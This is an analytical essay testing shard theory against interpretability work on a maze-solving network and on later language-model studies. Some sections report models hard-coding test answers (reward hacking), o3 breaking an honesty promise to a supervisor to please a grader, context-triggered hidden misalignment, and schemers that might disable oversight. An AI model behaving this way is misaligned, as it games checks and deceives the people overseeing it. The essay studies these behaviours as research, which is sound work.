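Dropping the distance between the cheese and the top-right square cut the accuracy from 82.4 to 75.9 percent, so its influence looks well supported. Dropping the path distance to the cheese lowered the accuracy by only half a percentage point, but the team had better evidence for the influence of path distance. When they edited mazes by hand to add steps between the fork and the cheese without moving either, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn toward the cheese.

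Dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered predictive accuracy by 0.7 points, but made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mazes that changed only this distance were harder to build, and the team's experience with them was mixed. The team concluded that the influence was probably real but the evidence was weak. So of the three influences that survived, the one Turner had predicted has the least support. Turner said the main thing he would change about the original post was its presentation of this effect as a headline result.

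The team's paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, October 2023), is less consistent. Its main text says the effect indicates that visual closeness to cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, but an appendix is more cautious. The appendix also reports the same regression for 12 of Langosco's other networks. The weight for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in eight of them, as Turner would expect, zero in three and positive in one. If positive and negative weights were equally likely, at least eight of the nine nonzero weights would be negative only about 2 percent of the time, so the result is some evidence for the effect. But straight-line distance and path distance to the cheese are so closely related that the straight-line weight could reflect part of the path distance's influence in every network.

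Even a clear confirmation would have given shard theory only modest support, because people could predict the effect for other reasons. One reader who answered Turner's questions expected straight-line distance to matter rather than distance through the maze, though he said he had talked with the team and might have picked up hints. Another gave the effect a 70 percent chance. If that was a fair estimate for someone who doubts shard theory, confirming the effect would multiply the odds on the theory by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The network's design also makes the effect unsurprising. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighboring parts of the picture, so cheese on one side of the maze affects few of the numbers computed for the other side until late in the process.

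Grietzer and Turner also described a rival to shard theory that explains the two better-supported influences. In this account, the mouse has one fixed set of preferences. It gains some value on each turn from being near the top right, gains a fixed amount from cheese, doesn't know that cheese ends the game, and values early gains more than late ones. Such a mouse would care how many steps away the cheese is, and would more readily make a detour for cheese near the top right. It would have no reason to care about the straight-line distance to the cheese as such, so the evidence against this account depends largely on that effect, which Grietzer and Turner were least sure of. They doubted that an account of this kind would hold up under close quantitative analysis, but thought it deserved a fair test.

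### The cheese vector

The team then changed the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, recorded the activations about halfway through the network, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is the cheese vector. It is a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a network's activations to change its behavior without retraining it.

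Suppose the network had only two activations at this point, and their values were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without. The cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the mouse later reaches a square where the activations would normally be (0, 0), the team subtracts the vector to get (−1, −1), and the network computes its action from those numbers. The real vector has 32,768 numbers.

At the starting square, the subtraction is bound to work because it turns (1, 3) back into (0, 2), which is what the network would compute if there were no cheese. But the team calculated the vector only once per maze, with the mouse at the start, and subtracted it wherever the mouse went. The activations are different at other squares, so the subtraction was not guaranteed to give a sensible result there.

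In 100 mazes, the subtraction reduced the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse usually headed for the top right instead. Random numbers of similar size made its movements incoherent, so the effect didn't come from disturbing the network in just any way. A fall from 0.81 to 0.03 is a cut of 96 percent, so the readers who had given a 90 percent cut a probability of 50 to 70 percent had been a little too cautious. (Their question concerned how often the mouse got the cheese, which isn't quite the same measure.)

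The team first supposed that the vector they had removed contained a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze should have worked in others. But adding it did almost nothing, and a vector from one maze had no effect in another where the cheese was somewhere else, so the team gave up the hypothesis.

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector keeps the network from detecting cheese at one particular location. This would explain why adding the vector has no effect, since the network already detects the cheese. It also implies that a vector from one maze should work in another if the cheese is in the same position, and it did, even when the cheese was up to about two squares away. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on the mouse's behavior as removing the cheese, but in a few it didn't,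 so the explanation is incomplete.

This is good experimental work, but it weakens the result as evidence for shards. The subtraction may mostly stop the network from detecting the cheese, without removing cheese as a goal. If so, even an agent whose only goal was cheese might head for the top right afterwards, because that is where the cheese had always been during training.

A second vector gives more evidence about whether the network has separate parts. Mini and colleagues made it from two versions of a maze, one of which had a path reaching farther into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse toward the corner, though subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. In the example they show, adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects, which surprised them. We would expect such edits to interfere with each other more if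 the network were Millidge's one big circuit.

### Redirecting the mouse

Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. He and Turner moved the cheese around and eventually found 11 channels that visibly followed it.

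Turner guessed that moving the positive activations would move the mouse, but he forgot to write this prediction down. Channel 55 normally marks the cheese with values of around 0.6. When the team set just one of 32,768 activations to 5.5, in another part of the channel's grid, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The method worked best for targets in the upper right. Mini and colleagues measured success for each square by calculating the geometric mean of the probabilities that the mouse would take each correct step along the direct path there. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 3 percent of the time. Real cheese attracted the mouse more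 strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the team hadn't found.

This makes it hard to grade one of the questions in TurnTrout's list. The question was whether the team could "easily" send the mouse to "a range of maze destinations", in at least 75 percent of mazes, by editing a given share of the activations. For a share of 0.01 percent, readers put the probability at anywhere from 1 to 40 percent. One reader thought it 75 percent likely that no edit within the listed limits would be enough. Changing a single activation, about 0.003 percent of the layer, often worked, but it failed for some destinations and throughout some mazes. The terms "easily" and "a range" were also undefined, so both the optimists and the pessimists could claim to have been right.

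The team also tested whether the 11 channels carry only the location of the cheese by replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. If they do, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 percent when it wasn't. So the channels mainly carry the location of the cheese, but seem to carry something else too.

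An earlier version of the test, which averaged the change in probabilities over every open square, gave weaker results. The average change was 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26 percent when it was elsewhere. For 11 other randomly picked channels, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 percent. Turner wrote that he would have expected a clearer difference if the hypothesis were true. The team suggested that they had happened to pick unusually influential channels, and supported this by comparing channel 55 with one other channel.

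Finding these channels doesn't by itself favor shard theory, because any agent that reliably gets cheese has to register where the cheese is. It is more informative that the redirected mouse sometimes ignored its new target, as the ordinary mouse sometimes ignores cheese, and did so more often when the target lay far from the route to the top right. This would be expected if an attraction to the top right competes with an attraction to cheese. But the rival agent with one fixed set of preferences would also be reluctant to go far out of its way.

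### More than two shards

Turner's team had expected to find two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner. In several mazes, including one of those they studied most, the mouse headed for neither and stopped well below the corner. The team at first treated these cases as exceptions. Shortly before publishing, they decided that this had been a mistake and that the network has more than two shards.

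The researchers deserve credit for reporting this. The mouse behaved in a way that their two-goal description ruled out, and they revised the description instead of leaving out the exceptions, so to that extent the result was a discovery.

But the new description rules out less than the old one. The team didn't say how many shards there are or what the others pursue, so it is hard to imagine a route through a maze that "more than two shards" would rule out. As with the extra shard in the juice example, the theory itself was never at risk of being refuted.

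The team could have made the idea of a third shard testable by naming the influence and connecting it with the training. They might have proposed, for instance, that moving right had brought reward more reliably than moving up in certain layouts. They could have checked that in the training mazes, then predicted in which new mazes the mouse would stop short of the corner. If the prediction failed, they would have had to give up the third shard. Without such a claim, the exceptions show that two goals are too few, but not that shards are the right way to describe the rest of the mouse's behavior.

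Turner had a better argument against a single goal. The network can't have learned only to go to the top-right region, because the mouse gets no reward for standing there and still has to find the cheese. It must at least have learned to behave differently far from the cheese and close to it. This is persuasive as a description of the mouse's behavior, but whether the network has two shards or one cheese-finding routine with two steps depends on how separate the circuits are, and the team had not set a standard for that.

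### Would a better agent simply seek cheese?

A commenter on the follow-up analysis thought we could learn little about smarter agents from such a weak network, and predicted that as agents improve, calling the system a cheese-finder would become simpler and more accurate than describing its shards. Turner replied that this network was already strong at its task. Langosco's team had trained a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer, and it also learned to get the cheese every time. Ulisse Mini had trained new networks with the original design, and they behaved much like the one the team studied.

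The commenter proposed training DreamerV3, an algorithm that also learns a model of its surroundings, on the same mazes with cheese in the same 5×5 region. The commenter would bet at even odds that the agent would get the cheese in more than 90 percent of new mazes, and gave it about a 20 percent chance of getting the cheese in more than 99 percent. Turner expected the agent to learn faster but still to miss the cheese sometimes. He would be somewhat surprised by a result above 90 percent and very surprised by one above 99 percent.

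These predictions are definite enough to score and concern the same experiment, but neither side reported running it, and the bet appears to be still open. Turner also said beforehand that the result wouldn't much affect the case for shard theory as applied to language models. He may be right, since language models learn very differently, but it means that losing the bet would have been only weak evidence against his theory where it matters most.

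They also disagreed about what would happen if the training mazes were more varied. The commenter expected that adding a second 5×5 region, in the bottom-right corner, would produce an agent that nearly always finds the cheese. Turner doubted that small changes to training would do this. He guessed that when the mouse missed the cheese, it would probably go far to the right and end up either high or low. But he thought there was a good chance of getting something closer to a general cheese-seeker if the cheese appeared in 25 squares scattered throughout the maze.

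Langosco's networks already offered a partial test. The commenter predicted that the network trained with cheese in a 15×15 region would get the cheese more than 95 percent of the time. Turner replied "Nice prediction!" with a graph from Langosco's paper, though he had found a few videos in which that mouse didn't go to the cheese. Many of the mazes are no bigger than 15×15, so the cheese could often appear anywhere in the maze during training. The commenter conceded that this made it a poor test of how the network handles new situations.

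*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies training in a similar maze, though with a fixed size and simpler layouts. It argues that trainers can use rare mazes in which the cheese is away from its usual corner. Giving these mazes more weight rewards the network for going to the cheese itself, so it should be more likely to pursue cheese in new situations. This supports the commenter's view that the mouse's divided behavior depends on narrow training, but it doesn't settle the bet about DreamerV3.

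A mouse that always went to the cheese wouldn't necessarily refute shard theory. If cheese had brought reward in every part of the maze, the theory would predict a cheese-shard active everywhere. Turner and the commenter disagreed about how much variety it takes to produce such a shard, and shard theory gives no figure for that.

### Later work on the network

In a project for a course on AI alignment, someone tested the same network in 15×15 mazes with no inner walls. The mouse headed for the top-right corner only when it was near the edges and corners, and in the middle its movements showed no consistent direction. If the network had a clear goal of reaching that corner, the mouse should have headed there from everywhere. When the experimenter added cheese, the mouse's behavior changed strongly near the cheese and hardly at all far away. This fits the idea that context activates a cheese-shard.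 The results fit less well with a corner-shard, at least in mazes so unlike those in training.

The experimenter then made a riskier prediction from shard theory. A simple program should be able to tell from the activations in early layers whether the maze contained cheese, but it should fail in later layers when the mouse was far from the cheese, because the network would have stopped using that information. The prediction failed. The program detected the cheese perfectly in most layers, whatever the distance, and was still right about 90 percent of the time at the final layer.

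The experimenter acknowledged this and looked for a different sign of activation, the amount by which adding cheese changes the numbers in each layer. In the later layers, the change was large when the mouse was next to the cheese and much smaller when it was about four squares away diagonally. That makes sense, because a network can contain information without using it. But the experimenter chose this measure after the first one had failed, and still concluded that the work supported shard theory's account of context. For a fair test, someone would have to predict how quickly the effect should fade with distance in another network, then apply the second measure to it.

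Another researcher proposed that the influences simply add together. On this account, individual components in the network, such as channel 121, respond to different inputs and push the mouse toward particular actions. The last layers add up the pushes, and the mouse goes wherever the total is greatest. The researcher considered this basically the shard theory picture. It is also close to the additive rule that Lang described, so someone could test whether the rule is wrong by measuring the pushes separately and predicting what the mouse will do when several are active.

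The cheese network is one result of one training process, and chance may have shaped it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of a related maze, where they had to choose between an object that matched the old goal in color and one that matched it in shape. Repeating the training with a different random seed could change which object an agent preferred. Mini's retrained cheese networks did behave alike, so chance may matter less in the maze Turner studied. But the finding is a problem for Chan's seventh thesis, that trainers can reliably shape values through the schedule of rewards.

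### From the maze to larger systems

Turner thought a network of this design basically couldn't learn to search explicitly for the best route, because convolutional layers are so badly suited to representing such a search. If he was right, the team was very unlikely to find a single goal that the network plans to achieve, even if more capable systems do have such goals. Shard theory predicted that they wouldn't find one, but anyone who knew how the network was built would have predicted the same.

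The maze experiment can't test the claim that shards that plan will take control either, because this network has no such shards. It also can't show whether an agent trained on many kinds of tasks comes to pursue reward itself, as Chan expects, because here reward came only from cheese. The team did show that a network trained by reinforcement learning can behave as if it had several goals, and that researchers can find and alter part of what guides it.

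After seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, Turner gave a 60 percent chance that the same method could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. He later counted this as part of the most successful prediction he had ever made. The prediction was risky, and colleagues had been skeptical. But it was about how easily people can edit a network, and someone who had never heard of shards could have made it after seeing the same mazes.

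## Evidence from language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Companies then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and put it through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually a program or another model, scores its answers. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Language models are much more like the AI systems that Pope and Turner hoped to understand than the cheese-seeking mouse is. Most of the evidence about their motives is newer than shard theory, so the theory could have predicted it. But shard theory is flexible enough to fit many results once they are known, so it matters who expected each result beforehand and whether the theory's skeptics would have expected it too.

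### Steering vectors and plain instructions

The cheese vector led Turner's team to conjecture that adding simple vectors to a model's activations could change many of the model's properties. In 2023, Turner and colleagues used such vectors to shift the topic and mood of text from GPT-2, an early language model. Researchers commonly make a vector the way the cheese vector was made, except that they first average the activations over many passages about one subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and over many about other things, and then subtract one average from the other.

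Later tests were less encouraging. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that a vector's effect varied widely across inputs, and on some inputs it produced the opposite of the intended behavior.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors with other methods on 500 concepts. The researchers used each method to work a concept into the answers that two of Google's small Gemma models gave to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is pulled toward the lowest one. An answer rated 2, 1 and 1 gets 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and an answer with any zero gets 0. A separate test measured how well each method detected a concept in a passage,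 scored as the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it.

| Method | What it changes | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | A small set of added numbers, trained on examples | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, using a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
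| Difference in means | Activations, using a subtraction like the one in the maze | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, using a feature that a second network found | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The plain subtraction was as good as any method at detecting a concept but poor at steering. Similarly, the student project on the maze network found that the network's late layers still contained information about cheese that no longer affected the mouse's behavior. Finding where a network represents something therefore may not reveal the shard concerned with it.

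In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend sparse autoencoders. They got scores close to LoRA's by using a supervised procedure to choose and label the features. But LoRA had scored well below prompting, or telling the model what to do, so prompting remained hard to improve on.

Turner had the same trouble at Google DeepMind. In 2025, he and Mark Kurzeja published an account of a project on Gemini, Google's main family of models, and Turner called the outcome "largely negative". They trained a vector directly on 256 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, adjusting it until adding it made correct answers more likely. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy on new questions by 16 percentage points, while putting the same 256 questions and their answers into the prompt raised it by only 4 points. After Google updated Gemini, the vector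 still added 17.6 points, bringing accuracy to 92.6 percent, but the prompt now reached 95 percent, and the team ended the project. They also discovered that an encouraging result on a second set of questions came from an error that had swapped the right and wrong answers.

The finding that prompts work better than steering vectors counts against steering as a practical tool, but it hardly affects shard theory. The theory doesn't imply that vectors should work better than prompts, and a model with a single goal might be just as easy to steer. A shard theorist can explain the result by saying that a prompt supplies the context that activates a shard, but could have explained the opposite result by saying that vectors act on shards directly. Since the theory fits either result, neither supports it.

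### Honest answers that taught cheating

A study of reward hacking came closer to testing how shards are supposed to form. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems and tests, at least one of which was wrong for each problem. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating those numbers as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

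Researchers instructed a model to pass the tests even if it had to use special cases, and it hacked 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten attempts at each problem, selected honest solutions, used another model to remove any remaining hacks, and checked many solutions by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 examples, each of which included the reasoning that came before the program. The model hacked less after this training if the prompts kept the original instruction. If the prompts left it out, the model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every program it had trained on was honest.

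The model's reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and included a remark that a test was wrong in 20 percent. This suggests that the model hacked more often on new problems because it had learned to reason about passing tests without being asked to.

Turner called the result a win for an idea he developed with Pope in 2022, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Here, training strengthened the thoughts about tests along with the honest programs that followed them. Many people think reinforcement learning just selects for behavior that scores well, in which case training on honest programs should have made the model more honest. Turner had suggested beforehand that correct labels might still produce bad behavior, though he said he hadn't predicted as precisely that suspicious reasoning would generalize.

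This is the best language-model evidence that shard theory's proponents predicted something, but several readers thought that people with other views would have predicted it too. One pointed out that engineers already generate text with a special prompt and then train models on that text without the prompt, so that the models behave as if it were still there. That reader was surprised only that the effect survived the filtering. Another noted that, long before 2022, researchers had discussed systems that get high reward for the wrong reasons. A third thought Turner deserved most of the credit anyway, because devising the experiment was harder than guessing the result once someone had described it. That is a good reason to value the idea as a guide to research, but it doesn't make the result stronger evidence, which depends on how likely the result was if the idea was wrong.

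One reader objected that the experiment had tested only a claim about written reasoning, while shard theory makes a claim about the computations inside the network. The reasoning was part of the text that the model trained on, so training naturally made similar reasoning more likely. But when training makes an answer more likely, it changes the network in whatever way most easily produces that answer, which might not strengthen the computation that first produced it. The reader thought the claim about internal computations was probably true to a large extent, but less certain than the claim about written reasoning.

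Other readers suggested training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be very informative. Most who guessed at the result expected the effect to disappear. If it persisted, including when one kind of model trained on another's programs, copying the written reasoning couldn't explain it. Turner's view about internal computations would then have passed a risky test.

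### The same answers under different instructions

Azarbal and her colleagues removed a request to hack from the training prompts, and the model hacked more. Two groups published a nearly opposite technique in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reduced hacking by adding such a request.

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on the given test, the model later hacked less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained on the same programs without that request. Asking for the unwanted behavior during training also reduced flattery, rude replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The effect was sometimes sensitive to wording. To reduce a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, "Behave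 as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. If the training prompts say that the model always speaks Spanish, it later answers in English, but often in capitals.

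Tan and colleagues think this happens because an instruction to speak Spanish makes the Spanish answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. This is plausible because, in ordinary fine-tuning, a training example pushes up the score of its next word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1. To test their explanation, the researchers taught a model that an assistant named Alice answers in capitals and one named Bob answers in Spanish. A prompt that relied on such an association prevented the habit only after the model had learned the association.

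Surprise can also explain much of what Azarbal and colleagues found. Without the instruction to pass the tests, GPT-4o-mini rarely writes about passing them, so such reasoning is surprising and training pushes hard toward it. Honest programs aren't very surprising, so the push toward honesty is weaker. For a model that usually hacks, though, honest programs are surprising. This fits the results when the team trained other models on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot before training, hacked less. Every model still hacked more than it did after training with the instruction left in.

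Shard theory fits these results, because a behavior that training strengthens only under an instruction should mostly stay tied to that instruction. But the explanation by surprise fits them too, gives more detail about how strong the effect should be, and makes no use of shards. A shard theorist could adopt it as an account of how credit assignment works in these networks, but then the two explanations would no longer compete, and the results couldn't favor shard theory. The results also came from fine-tuning on chosen examples, so they show how instructions affect what a model learns from the same answers. Instructions may have a different effect when a model learns from the same reward.

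The effect of context is even clearer in a study of bad behavior that ordinary tests miss. When researchers fine-tune a model to write insecure code, it may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that supposed fixes often leave this behavior in place under certain conditions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish recipes containing poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but gave them 4.3 percent of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave them 8.7 percent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

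Inoculation left similar traces. Sentences resembling the training instruction could later trigger the bad behavior, even if they meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues say that Anthropic has used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its production Claude models. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 paper on reward hacking, which found that bad behavior could survive later safety training in some contexts but not others. Dubiński and colleagues used fine-tuning in their own experiments, but they found less of this hidden misbehavior when they made the training more like Anthropic's.

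A model that behaves well when the prompt is about the road and badly when it is about the sea looks very much like one with a shard that certain contexts activate. This behavior would be hard to explain by a single goal that guides the model the same way in every context. But Dubiński and colleagues explain the results by "conditional personas", meaning that the model has learned to play different characters and cues in the prompt select one. Their explanation predicts the fishing-trip result equally well.

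One of their findings is harder for a simple version of shard theory to explain. They mixed insecure code with harmless conversations and asked the model to format its answers like code. Overall, GPT-4o misbehaved more often as the share of insecure code rose, from 22.3 percent of answers when a fifth of the examples were insecure to 25 percent when nine tenths were. On some questions, however, misbehavior peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. If training on bad examples just strengthens a bad shard, more of them shouldn't weaken it. A shard theorist could propose another shard that becomes strong only at high shares of insecure code, but she would have to say which questions it affects before seeing the answers.

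### Models that aim at the score

Shard theory's most clearly falsifiable prediction was about reward. Turner thought it very unlikely that agents would end up making decisions mainly on the basis of reward. A language model never receives anything like the taste of sugar, but it can know that a grader will score its work and try to produce what the grader will score highly. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

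Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that wants to help its users and one that wants a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, describes a way to distinguish them. Two copies of a model were fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with a different set for each copy. One set describes a grader that rewards one way of writing code and users who prefer another. The other set reverses these preferences. The more the model's code changes to follow the grader, the more reward-seeking it is.

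Reversing both preferences solves a problem that spoiled an earlier version of the test. If a model reads only that graders like a certain style, it may infer that users like it too and adopt it to please them. The researchers also kept the grader's preference out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognize the test and do what the testers appear to want.

They measured the change in log-odds, as in the juice example. Let R₁ be the rate of some behavior when the grader favors it and the other party opposes it, and R₂ the rate when the preferences are reversed. The gap is

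ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified each model's target.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its work only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also followed the grader more as training went on, while its preferences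 between users, leadership and European law changed little.

The late version's 87 percent is about the same as its rate of broken promises before it had read any of the documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task didn't make it more dishonest. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty did make it much more honest, which shows that its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader.

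Training a model to hack had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, such training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite work in which Anthropic researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 and steered against it. This changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward during training, so the model must have been using the representation. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that the actions of OpenAI's agents in a July 2026 incident seemed aimed mainly at understanding how an automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

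These findings don't yet prove Turner's forecast wrong. The o3 versions came from the middle of training and had no safety training, the tests covered only coding tasks, and a model can follow a grader in those tasks without deciding mainly on the basis of reward. Turner also made a weaker forecast, that agents would care at least somewhat about reward for its own sake. The study can't settle that one either, because its definition of reward-seeking includes models that please the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

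They do weaken the general claim that reward is a poor guide to what a trained agent pursues. Højmark and colleagues expect future models to seek reward more, for nearly the same reason Chan gave in 2022, which is that aiming at the score works across many kinds of tasks. On this question, Chan's prediction has held up better so far than shard theory's.

A shard theorist can still explain the result. Unlike the baby with the juice, who knew nothing about her reward circuit, a language model is trained on a lot of text about graders. If it reasons about what the grader will check and then gets a high score, credit assignment should strengthen that reasoning. The model would acquire a grader-shard, most active on tasks like those in its training. Consistent with this, Højmark and colleagues say that a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

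This explanation follows from what Pope and Turner wrote about credit assignment, so it wasn't added only to save the theory. But it came after the result, and it lets shard theory accommodate both a model that ignores reward and one that pursues it. To make the explanation testable, someone would have to say when a grader-shard should form. For example, a company could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, but withhold reward from one copy whenever its written reasoning mentions the grader. If thoughts about the grader create the shard, that copy's behavior should depend less on the grader's preferences. The copy might also learn to hide its reasoning, so the researchers would have to measure its behavior with something like the invented documents.

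### Selection instead of history

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a rival account, the behavioral selection model. While shard theory starts from what training strengthened along the way, they ask which patterns of thought would lead to their own survival, given what training selects for.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, describes three kinds of pattern that could survive. A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or influence over the finished system, for its own sake. A schemer pursues that influence as a means to some long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happened to score well in training, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and flattering the user. The kludge is very close to what Pope and Turner would call a set of shards.

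All three could behave identically in training and differ only later, for instance when a schemer gets a chance to disable human oversight. So we can't use the model to predict which kind a company will get, and a finding that o3 follows its grader fits both a fitness-seeker and a schemer. The model does rule some things out, since a pattern that keeps lowering a system's reward shouldn't last, however much earlier training strengthened it.

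That conflicts with shard theory, at least with its sixth thesis, that values depend heavily on the path of training. A reader of the study by Azarbal and colleagues suggested testing whether a model that has learned to hack from honest examples would stop after ordinary reinforcement learning in which hacks never count as successes. Another reader expected that enough further training on honest examples would eventually push hacking below its original level, perhaps to zero. If two models went through the same long second stage of training and the one with the bad start still hacked more, its history would matter in the way shard theory claims. If the difference soon vanished, the result would favor the selection model. The original study doesn't settle this, because 146 examples are too few to show what prolonged selection would do.

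### When a model can think about its own motives

The follow-up also identifies a large gap in the behavioral selection model, which leaves out reflection and deliberation, though these may be the main cause of an AI system's motives. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from what helped their ancestors survive, and the follow-up predicts something similar in AI systems once they can remember more, communicate with each other and influence their own learning. Pope and Turner had acknowledged the same gap in their account of people.

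In the 2026 forum discussion, the participant who expects reflection to make later systems pursue reward compares them with people. The participant argues that shard theory describes animals better than adult humans, because an animal with no concept of reward can't aim at it, while people sometimes do, as when someone plans a weekend around having fun. A more intelligent network may likewise form an accurate concept of reward and decide to pursue it, or settle conflicts among its shards by adopting one overall goal. The o3 results give some support to the first part of this argument, because the model became more responsive to the grader as training continued. They don't show that reflection caused the change, since credit assignment could have strengthened a habit of checking what the grader rewards even if the model never considered what it ought to value.

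Højmark and colleagues warn against relying on a model's written reasoning to learn which considerations came up and which won, because the reasoning often doesn't match what the model finally does and may leave things out. They report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. Freud faced a similar problem when he asked patients why they had stopped talking, but nobody could check his guesses against a patient's brain.

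Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning and see whether its behavior changes. For example, if a model reasons about its promise, then about the grader, and breaks the promise, they could delete the sentence about the grader and let the model continue from there. If it still breaks the promise, the written reasoning wasn't deciding the outcome, and past reward would have to influence the model some other way. If it keeps the promise, shards may matter mostly by determining which thoughts come up, and shard theory would need to explain how thoughts compete, as well as actions. Pope and Turner describe how shards bid for plans, but their description isn't yet enough to predict which result to expect.
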